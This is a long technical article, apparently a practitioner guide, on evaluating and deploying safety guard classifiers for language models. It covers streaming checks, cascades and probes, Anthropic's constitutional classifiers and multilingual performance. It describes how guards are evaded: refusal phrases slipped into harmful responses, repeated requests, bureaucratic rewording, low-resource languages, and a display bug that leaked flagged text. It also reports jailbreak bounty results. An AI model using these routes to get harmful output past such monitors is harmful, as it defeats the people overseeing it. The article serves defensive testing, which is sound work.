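Adding any sentence changes some verdicts, so the table's figures need to be compared with the control column. By that comparison, Llama Nemotron's 5.6% is no evidence of a refusal shortcut. WildGuard's 37.7% is strong evidence of one, and means that its recall could fall from 67% to about 30%. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones. The effect also appeared when the phrases were placed elsewhere in the response, and on other test sets.

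Nvidia trained its two guards on Aegis 2.0, a dataset that includes many kinds of harmless response, such as explanations of a danger and offers of other help. This variety may have kept the guards from relying on refusals. But they also differ from the others in ways besides their training data, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain a guard with and without the varied examples.

### Removing the shortcut

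Feng and colleagues' fix switches off the parts of a guard that connect refusal phrases with safety. They first collect 300 cases in which adding a phrase changes a correct verdict, along with 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers. They then use training to find which attention heads and neurons to remove so that the errors disappear but the guard's normal behaviour stays the same. They permanently set those parts to zero. The guard's other weights don't change, and it takes no longer to run.

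The procedure removed at most 8.6% of a guard's attention heads and neurons, but it cut the average detection failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The guards that also report refusals could still recognise genuine ones, with an average F1 of 86.6%, down from 87.1%.

Average F1 for harmfulness barely moved, from 75.3% to 75.0%, but recall rose, so precision must have fallen. For the smallest Llama Guard, the published figures imply that the false positive rate on harmless responses rose from about 6% to 12%. For WildGuard, it rose from 2% to 3%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from guards flagging both harmful and harmless responses more often, and an operator should reset the threshold before comparing the two versions.

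Operators who use a general language model as a judge may be able to fix the problem with a better prompt. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that refusal phrases swayed some judges but hardly affected others. In their tests, telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the content reduced its error rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

A developer training a new guard can address the cause by adding harmful responses that contain a refusal, which are missing from the data. The data also needs harmless refusals with similar phrasing, or the guard might learn to flag every refusal as harmful and block the target model's safest answers.

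### A test with two responses to the same request

Minimal pairs work for responses too. The tester collects one harmful and one harmless response to each request, ideally of similar length. A prompt-only guard has an AUROC of 0.5 on these pairs, as it does on conversations that end in the same message, and any score above that comes from reading the response. The set should include both harmful and harmless requests, and the harmless responses should include refusals, safety advice and factual explanations.

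Annotators should answer the three questions separately. They can judge the request before seeing any response, then decide whether the response is harmful in context, and finally decide whether the model refused. Asking about refusal last makes them less likely to substitute it for reading the content.

Evaluations should report the false positive rate on harmless responses separately for harmful and harmless requests. If a guard flags 2% of ordinary exchanges but 40% of refusals of harmful requests, it is probably basing its decision on the request rather than the response. Such a guard would still score well on a dataset where harmful prompts nearly always receive harmful responses.

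To check for the refusal shortcut, the tester can adapt the disclaimer test by adding refusal phrases to harmful responses instead of disclaimers to harmful requests. Neutral sentences again serve as the control.

If 3.66% of responses are harmful, as in the study of seven models, a tester has to go through about 5,500 responses to find 200 harmful ones. The tester can save work by adding extra harmful cases, as long as the product's reported precision is calculated for the rate at which harmful responses naturally occur.

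### Requests to stop whatever the model answers

In the seven-model study, models gave 20,730 harmless answers to malicious prompts. If only harmful responses matter, there was no need to block the prompts in those cases. One objection is that each answer is a single random sample, so a model that refused once may comply when the user sends the same request again.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without any attempt to disguise them. They compared each model's single most predictable response with 10,000 random ones:

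| Target model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the responses, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" response to 63% of requests even if the model always refused. Its error rate can't have been that high for every model, since it found no harmful responses to 82% of the requests to Olmo. The figures for the other models could still be somewhat inflated.

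Repeated requests also give a response guard repeated chances to fail. If the target model answers a request harmfully with probability q, and the guard has recall R on those answers, the chance that at least one harmful answer gets through in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q(1 − R))ⁿ,

provided that the attempts and the guard's errors are independent. With q = 0.1% and R = 90%, the chance is 0.01% for one attempt and about 10% for 1,000. A prompt guard with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict every time, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing. Rewording it still might, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

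For most harmful requests, few users will try a thousand times, and limiting repeated requests would have fewer downsides than blocking every such request. The case for stopping the prompt is much stronger when one harmful answer could contribute to many deaths, because even a very small chance of producing one is too high. Mishra and colleagues, who otherwise argue against rejecting prompts, accept keeping a prompt check for the most severe categories.

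A refused request can also be worth recording, because it is evidence of what the user wants. If a user asks how to poison a dog and the model refuses, the request is still a reason to suspect the next question. If the application discards the prompt verdict whenever the response is safe, that evidence is missing from any running score the guard keeps, and reviewers can't see that someone has made the same request twenty times.

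Recording disrupts the user less than blocking does, because the user still gets an answer, but it reduces privacy. In the seven-model study, keeping every exchange with a malicious prompt would have meant storing about 14 harmless responses for each harmful one. Many of the prompts were injections that contained no dangerous request, and on a live product some would come from researchers or novelists. An operator can limit the loss of privacy by recording only severe categories, keeping the records for a short time and requiring more than one flagged request before a person reads them.

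## Choosing when the response is checked and what it costs

A chatbot usually shows its answer while the target model is still generating it. An operator who checks responses must decide whether the guard runs during generation or afterwards, and whether the user waits for the verdict. These choices determine how much harmful text can reach the user and how much compute the checks take.

### Four arrangements

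Suppose a message is 100 tokens long and the answer is 640. The target model generates 50 tokens per second, so the answer takes 12.8 seconds.

| Arrangement | What the guard receives | When it can stop the answer | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check only | The message | Before the answer starts | 100 |
| Separate prompt and response checks | The message, then the answer without the message | Before the answer starts, or during it if the response check is a streaming one | 740 |
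| Check of the finished exchange | The message and the whole answer | After the last token | 740 |
| Exchange classifier | The conversation and the answer so far | Before the answer starts or at any point during it | 740 |

The last three arrangements process the same amount of text, more than seven times as much as a prompt check. They can still need different amounts of compute, because operators may choose guards of different sizes and some guards have to reread the text at every check.

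If the reply to the tiger question recommends stealing a tiger from a zoo, a prompt check has already let the question through and cannot act later. A separate response check can flag the advice, but it cannot flag a reply that is unsafe only in context. A check of the finished exchange can catch both kinds of reply, but only after the 12.8 seconds it takes to write the tiger answer. An exchange classifier can also catch both, and it can stop the tiger answer as soon as the theft comes up.

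### Checking one token at a time

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has two classification heads. One scores the user's message once, at its last token, and the other scores the answer after every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the calculation for the risk label. From the vector h that the guard's language model produces for the newest token, the head computes

risk = softmax(W · LayerNorm(V h)),

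where V and W are learned weights and LayerNorm rescales the numbers. Softmax turns the result into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The guard keeps its earlier computations in memory, so each new token adds only one step.

A guard without this design has to start again at every check. To measure the difference, the Qwen Team cut answers into pieces of 32 tokens and resubmitted everything written so far to the generative version of Qwen3Guard whenever a new piece arrived. For a 640-token answer, that means 20 checks and

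32 + 64 + … + 640 = 6,720

answer tokens, more than ten times the length of the answer. The streaming version reads each token only once, so its processing time grew almost in proportion to length.

Training a streaming guard requires a label for every token, but most datasets have only one label per answer. To find where an unsafe answer turns unsafe, the team cut it off after each token and had several language models complete it. A cut-off text counted as risky if the generative guard labelled at least 85% of the completions unsafe or controversial. Language models can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so a separate model also judged the cut-off text as it stood. The team then gave the answer's original label to the first token at which both tests indicated harm and to every token after it.

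Checking every token, like checking in chunks, gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop 47% of harmless 640-token answers. Qwen3Guard therefore flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. Under the same assumptions, this would reduce the rate to about 0.06%. The real benefit is smaller because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together.

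Streaming reduces accuracy somewhat because the guard has to judge text before it is complete. The 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages an F1 of 81.1 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the generative version. Both averages use the better of strict and loose mode on each benchmark, so they are somewhat inflated.

To test how quickly the guard reacts, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers. In about 86% of these answers, the guard first raised a flag within that sentence. Answers that include the target model's written reasoning are harder. In a set of 569 such answers, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The team had removed answers on which annotators disagreed, so the guard may perform worse on ambiguous answers.

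An operator also has to connect the guard to the target model. Qwen's sample code passes each token to the guard as a number from Qwen's vocabulary, so an application whose target model uses another vocabulary has to convert the text first. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3 Guard Stream* says the guard also needs custom code from Hugging Face and doesn't run on version 5 of the Transformers library.

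### Holding text back or withdrawing it

If the guard checks only the finished exchange, the operator can hold back the entire answer until the check is done. In the example above, the user would then look at an empty screen for 12.8 seconds. The operator can also show the answer immediately and remove it if the guard flags it, but by then the user may have read or copied it. Removing the answer is even less useful when the recipient is a program, which may already have acted on the text.

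A streaming guard allows a compromise, in which the application keeps only the most recent tokens off the screen. If it holds back B tokens and the guard raises its flag D tokens after the harm begins, the user sees

max(0, D − B)

harmful tokens. With a buffer of 40 tokens, a flag after 25 tokens comes in time, while a flag after 100 tokens lets 60 through. The buffer delays the start of the answer by 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens per second, and after that the text appears at its normal speed.

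Once the guard has flagged an answer, the application can stop it or have the target model try again. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests retries with a method called CARE, which goes back to an earlier point in the text and steers the target model towards a safer continuation. The test used a 40-token buffer and allowed up to five attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% when graded by a larger Qwen model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% when graded by WildGuard. The share still not rated safe therefore differs considerably between the two graders, at 14.3% and 4.3%.

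Retries made users wait an extra 70 tokens on average (1.4 seconds at the assumed speed), and 101 tokens when the target model reasoned before answering. Most prompts in the safety test were harmful, so ordinary users would probably wait much less.

### Anthropic's separate checks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, which used two separate classifiers. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the answer token by token and stopped it when the score crossed a threshold. A language model generated the training examples from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

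The team wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. They invited 405 people to find one that worked on a prototype that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of work, none of the 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it far too strict to use.

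On a random tenth of the participants' queries, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the prompt check added and 0.5% with both the prompt and response checks. The prompt check therefore stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the response check stopped three quarters of the rest. These rates appear to be for the strict prototype, so a prompt check with a usable threshold would probably let more attacks through.

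A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, was more practical. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks of types excluded from its training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or only 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

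A software fault made one report from the prototype test look like a universal jailbreak. The application sent up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier flagged the text. A tester should therefore check what reaches the user's screen as well as the guard's verdicts. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says that a bug bounty for the first system produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report none, so that count probably includes testing done after their paper.

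### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, Anthropic, January 2026) describes weaknesses that further testing found in the separate checks. These checks missed some exchanges because neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful enough on its own.

The team replaced both checks with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then rescores the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives. They didn't need to train it specially, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on exchanges. Reusing cached computations avoids reprocessing the conversation for every batch.

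Paid testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk failure if it gets more than five answers that are at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such failures in 695,000 queries to the system with separate checks, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The failure rate fell by about half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million queries, while the compute for the checks rose by about 50%.

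The evidence for this improvement is weak because there were only 15 failures in total. If the two systems had the same underlying failure rate, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of them by chance about a quarter of the time. For attacks that worked on all eight questions, the rates are even closer, at four in 695,000 and one in 226,000.

The tests also differed in other ways. The separate checks protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little. The exchange classifier also read answers with a larger model than the old response check used, which explains the extra compute and might explain some of the improvement. The query counts include only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so how strictly each system refuses queries affects whose queries are counted.

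Like the failure rates, the time it took to find attacks suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break than the separate checks. Testers reported an average of 27 hours for the four attacks that worked on every question against the separate checks, and 100 hours for the only such attack against the exchange classifier. But one attack is too few to establish a typical time.

### A cheap classifier before an expensive one

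A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. If the first stage costs a share c of the second stage's price per exchange and passes on a share p of the traffic, the cascade costs

c + p

of what the second stage would cost on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues used a first stage at about one third of the second's cost, and it passed on about 10% of the traffic. The total is

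1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share the paper reports. Its share is this large because it runs on every exchange, though each run costs only a third as much as the expensive classifier. Halving the fraction of exchanges passed on to the expensive classifier would lower the total only to 0.38, while halving the first stage's cost per exchange would lower it to 0.27.

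The first stage can be allowed to raise many false alarms because its flags only trigger another check. Its misses are more serious because the second stage never receives those exchanges. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of the ones it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

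The complete cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model alone reduced the cost threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for cascading, somewhat less than the 2.3 in the simple calculation.

Testers found five high-risk failures in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of those attacks worked on every question. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't mean that none exists.

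### Probes as the first stage

The cheapest first stage is a probe that reuses the target model's activations. Anthropic's probe combines the activations from all layers at token t into one vector ψ and computes

score = σ(v · ψ + b),

where v and b are learned and σ converts the result into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with a 27-billion-parameter model. A probe on that model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

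The probe learns from exchanges that have only one label each, even though a harmful answer may begin with harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those paragraphs a low score. The team instead averages the logits over 16 tokens to get a smoothed logit z, then gives each position t the weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

with τ = 1. A position with a smoothed logit of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a logit of −2. Low scores early in a harmful answer therefore cost the probe little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot.

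On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the logits of the probe and the second-stage classifier worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The team used the test data to choose the best weighting for each pair, although equal weights did nearly as well.

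Karne had less success with probes and averaging, but those probes read only the prompt. Anthropic's probe also reads the answer, and the team trained it on a large dataset about a few kinds of weapons. An operator shouldn't expect the same result from a small probe for general harm. Operators who reach the target model only through another company's service can't use probes, because probes need the model's activations.

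### The production system and its remaining failures

Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. It then averages the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's. Here is how the four systems compare, with compute relative to the separate checks:

| System | Compute | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Production traffic refused |
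|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and doesn't depend on a handful of events. If the separate checks still add 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as they did in 2025, the final system adds about 0.8%.

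The gain in robustness is much less certain. With only one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the final system's failure rate extends to about 28 per million, above the rate measured for the separate checks. Testers took 30 hours to find that failure, and in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing they found no attack that worked on all eight questions.

The final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic during a month-long trial in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the separate checks refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have come from changes other than the probe and the cascade. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the flag rate isn't a false positive rate. The classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon, and a guard that also detects fraud, hate and self-harm would probably flag more.

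*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some specially constructed language models, no prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model and lacks access to the model's internals. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. The proof doesn't estimate how often filters fail on ordinary models.

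### The cost of reasoning guards

The guards that use the most compute write out their reasoning before each verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of the company's recent launches. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so 16% is closer to a peak than to a typical share. Using these guards lets the company change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

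OpenAI uses a cascade to limit the compute spent on review. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, high-recall classifiers select relevant content for an internal model called Safety Reasoner to review. These classifiers screen for topics, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's cascade screens for attacks. A topic filter may send many harmless biology questions to the second stage, so the compute required depends on how often the product's users discuss the subject.

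A larger reasoning model doesn't always give better verdicts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on the company's moderation benchmark. On ToxicChat, the smaller model scores 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%. The larger model did better on a harder internal test, which required applying several policies to each text and getting every label right. It scored 46.3%, and the smaller one scored 43.6%. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be cheaper and better when the policy is stable.

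To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues the conversation. If the verdict comes late, the system can still block the next answer or send the conversation to a reviewer. Background checking works poorly for content such as weapon instructions, because the user may have saved them before the verdict arrives.

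## Testing languages other than English

Almost all the guard tests described so far used English. A guard that does well on them can still miss harmful requests in Swahili or flag most harmless questions in Hindi, and an average over many languages can hide both problems. These errors have several causes that need different fixes, so a tester has to find out why a guard fails in a language as well as how often.

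### Four causes of failure

The guard's developers trained it from a general language model, called its base model. If the base model's original training data included little text in a language such as Javanese, the guard may not be able to interpret requests in that language.

A guard can also interpret a language correctly without having learned which messages in it are harmful, because most safety labels are attached to English text. For example, HaloGuard's developers translated only the harmful prompts for an early version, so the classifier learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, it flagged harmless text, such as a Chinese sentence about nice weather, with near certainty. HaloGuard is built on a Qwen model, so it almost certainly interpreted the sentence correctly.

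A guard's scores can shift between languages even when it still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. If all its scores are lower in Korean than in English, a threshold chosen on English traffic will catch too few harmful Korean messages.

Finally, what counts as harmful differs by place. Selling cannabis is legal with a license in Canada and a serious crime in Singapore, so a question about how to start selling it may deserve different verdicts in the two countries. People in both write in English, so the guard can't determine from the language of a message which country's rules apply, and only the operator can supply that information.

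### Telling the causes apart

A tester can detect shifted scores by comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, with recall at the threshold used for English. In this invented example, the guard misses 59% of harmful messages in both Korean and Javanese:

| | English | Korean | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Recall at the English threshold | 80% | 41% | 41% |
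| False positive rate at the English threshold | 5% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Recall with the threshold reset to a 5% false positive rate | 80% | 75% | 24% |

In Korean, the guard separates harmful from harmless messages almost as well as it does in English, and lowering the threshold recovers most of the harmful messages it missed. In Javanese, the guard separates the two poorly, and resetting the threshold reduces false alarms but lowers recall even further.

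A low AUROC can mean that the base model doesn't understand the language or that the guard was trained on too few labelled examples in that language. To find out which, the tester can ask the base model to translate the misclassified messages into English. If the translations are accurate, more labelled examples will probably help, but if they are wrong, the developer may need a different base model.

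Testing for local differences in harm requires prompts by native speakers, since translated English prompts mostly describe harms familiar to English speakers. But native prompts may also be harder for reasons unrelated to language, so the tester should translate them into English as well:

| Origin of the prompts | English version | Version in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | Usual performance | Effect of the language |
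| Written by native speakers of the other language | Effect of unfamiliar content | Both effects together |

Suppose recall is 90% and 85% in the first row, and 65% and 60% in the second. Unfamiliar content then lowers recall by 25 percentage points, and the language itself lowers it by only 5. Annotators should label the native prompts twice, once under the operator's general policy and once under local rules. Prompts whose two labels differ need a policy decision before anyone can count them as errors.

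The test data also needs checking. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) found plainly harmless questions labelled harmful in multilingual benchmarks, including one that asked who was getting married. That example comes from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. In a later study, native speakers rated its 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found notable problems in 106 of them.

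### What guards score in different languages

Vajjala's study is one of the few tests of guards by someone who wasn't also presenting a new guard. It covers 18 languages and five guards: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian. Results for all five varied widely by language. The smaller Granite Guardian caught some MultiJail prompts in English but labelled the same prompts safe in up to five of that dataset's nine other languages.

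The Granite models did best overall, although all five guards appear to have learned from labelled examples in English only. Vajjala suggests that Granite's base model may know more languages. But both Granite models flagged too many harmless prompts, and the gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was much larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. A test made only of harmful prompts, as MultiJail is meant to be, would not have shown this.

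The Granite models had their highest average accuracy on Aya Red-teaming, the only one of the four datasets whose prompts are not translations. The datasets also cover different kinds of harm, so this doesn't show that untranslated prompts are easier to classify. Vajjala ran compressed versions of most of the guards on a laptop, which may have lowered some scores.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper that presents a competing guard, gives results for individual languages. These are F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts that people translated or adapted for each language:

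| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Korean | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.8 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 83.6 |

WildGuard has the best score in English and the worst in Arabic. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes the training data for Nvidia's multilingual Nemotron guard, lists WildGuard among the guards without dedicated multilingual support. Llama Guard 3 is consistent across languages but poor in all of them, so a small gap between languages is not enough reason to choose a guard. The last column is also an average. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports the same benchmark the same way, combining 30 languages under "Others", so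 an operator serving one of those 30 learns little about that language from either source.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested whether guards can apply local rules. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages, then generated prompts directly in each language. The benchmark has 13 settings, with separate ones for French in France and in Canada. For each rule, the team wrote a prompt that violates it and a safe version with as few changes as possible. The table compares results on these simple prompts with average F1 on six older multilingual benchmarks:

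| Guard | Average F1, older benchmarks | Recall, local rules | False positive rate, local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 77 | 67% | 22% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 76 | 59% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 69 | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 71 | 94% | 27% |
| BabelGuard (7B) | 82 | 99% | 6% |

The comparison is uneven. GPT-OSS-Safeguard and BabelGuard received the relevant rule with each prompt, while the other three guards did not. BabelGuard, the team's own guard, was also trained on data produced by the same process as the test. Some of the rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, and an ordinary guard would not be expected to classify a breach of those as harmful content. The low recall of the three guards that did not receive the rules is therefore better evidence that they lack the local policy than that they handle the languages poorly.

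When the team rewrote the violations as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 4%. Much of this drop probably comes from the wording, because English is one of the 13 settings and Karne found a similar weakness with indirect English requests.

These tests omit many widely spoken languages. *BabelSafe* covers no language of South Asia, Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. *PolyGuard* (2025) covers 17 languages and *CultureGuard* nine. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish, notes that Llama Guard supports only eight languages, not including Polish. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) is a policy benchmark devoted to African languages. Operators will have to build their own tests for most of the world's languages.

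### How an average hides Hindi

Astroware reports that the smaller HaloGuard wrongly flags 23.9% of harmless prompts on average across languages. The results by language group look very different. In this table, the number of languages comes from PolyGuardPrompts, the multilingual test set released with PolyGuard:

| Language group | Number of languages | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
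|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 10 | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 3 | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 1 | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 1 | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 1 | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Weighting each group by its number of languages gives

(22.1 + 10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) / 17 = 23.9,

exactly the published average. The "Indic" row is therefore almost certainly Hindi alone, and the "Southeast Asian" row is Thai alone. HaloGuard's training data includes seven other Indic languages and seven African ones, but these results don't appear to cover them.

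Ten European languages make up most of the average, while Hindi contributes one seventeenth. If HaloGuard flagged every harmless Hindi prompt, the average share of harmless prompts flagged would rise only to 25.7%. At the measured rates, the expected share for a product whose messages are half Hindi and half English is 45.3%, if its harmless messages resemble those in the test.

The choice of English baseline also affects how large the gap appears. Astroware compares Hindi with the 4.3% rate on its English benchmarks, which makes the Hindi rate about 16 times as high. The English rate on the same multilingual test is 22.1%, so language and content together raise the rate by a factor of three, which is still a severe failure.

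A new threshold for Hindi would only partly help. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, HaloGuard's error rates imply an AUROC of about 0.78 in Hindi and 0.99 in English. Raising the Hindi threshold until the false positive rate matched the English rate of 22.1% would reduce recall from 94% to about 63%.

The share of harmful examples in the training data can't by itself explain why the guard does worse on Indic and Southeast Asian languages, though Astroware attributes the problem to it. The share is 28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, but it is even lower for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the guard does far better. Script alone can't explain the problem either, since Chinese and Arabic also use non-Latin scripts. The 4-billion-parameter version still flags 60.7% of harmless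 Hindi prompts, so a larger model of the same kind isn't enough to fix the problem.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer a way to divide failures among several causes at once. The "guardrails" they measured are the target models' own refusals, not separate guards. They sent the MultiJail prompts in ten languages to models from five companies under several sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

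The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. If a student fails an exam question, the student may be weak or the question hard, and one result can't show which. When many students answer many questions, a statistical model can estimate both. Here each configuration is a student, each prompt is a question, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

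P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts a number into a probability. The model's general tendency to answer safely is θ, and δ is the change in that tendency in one language. On the other side, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language for all prompts, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

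Suppose α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, and the other terms are zero. The probability of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the probability falls to 73%. If one Swahili prompt also has a τ of 1.5, perhaps because of a bad translation, the probability for that prompt is 38%.

The pattern of failures distinguishes the terms. A model that fails on most prompts in every language has a low θ, and a prompt that most models fail on in every language has a high β. If most models fail on a prompt only in Swahili, the method attributes those failures to τ. To put the languages on a common scale, Zhang and colleagues set the three language terms to zero for English and kept τ close to zero for 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages.

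English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations (combinations of model and sampling setting), including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. The 22 probably represent only six or seven models. Across the Grok configurations, harmful answers were more common in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). Only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed a failure to understand the prompt, so that explains little of the difference. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

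In Javanese, 44% of prompts had an unusually large added difficulty, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. These prompts often concerned physical harms such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations were common among the extreme cases. One translator had turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. Native speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of the 30 extreme cases they examined that had perfect translations.

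A tester could apply the same method to guards by counting a flag as correct on harmful prompts and a pass as correct on harmless ones. Without the harmless prompts, the tester couldn't distinguish more accurate classification from a shift in scores.

### One question in twelve languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) also measured target models. They wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. For one question about caste superiority, the label was "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

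All the translated versions of a prompt received the same label from a given model only 12.8% of the time. This measure is strict, since even if each label had an independent 84% chance of matching the usual one for that prompt, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. On a less strict measure in the same paper, consistency ranged from 58% to 85%, depending on the model.

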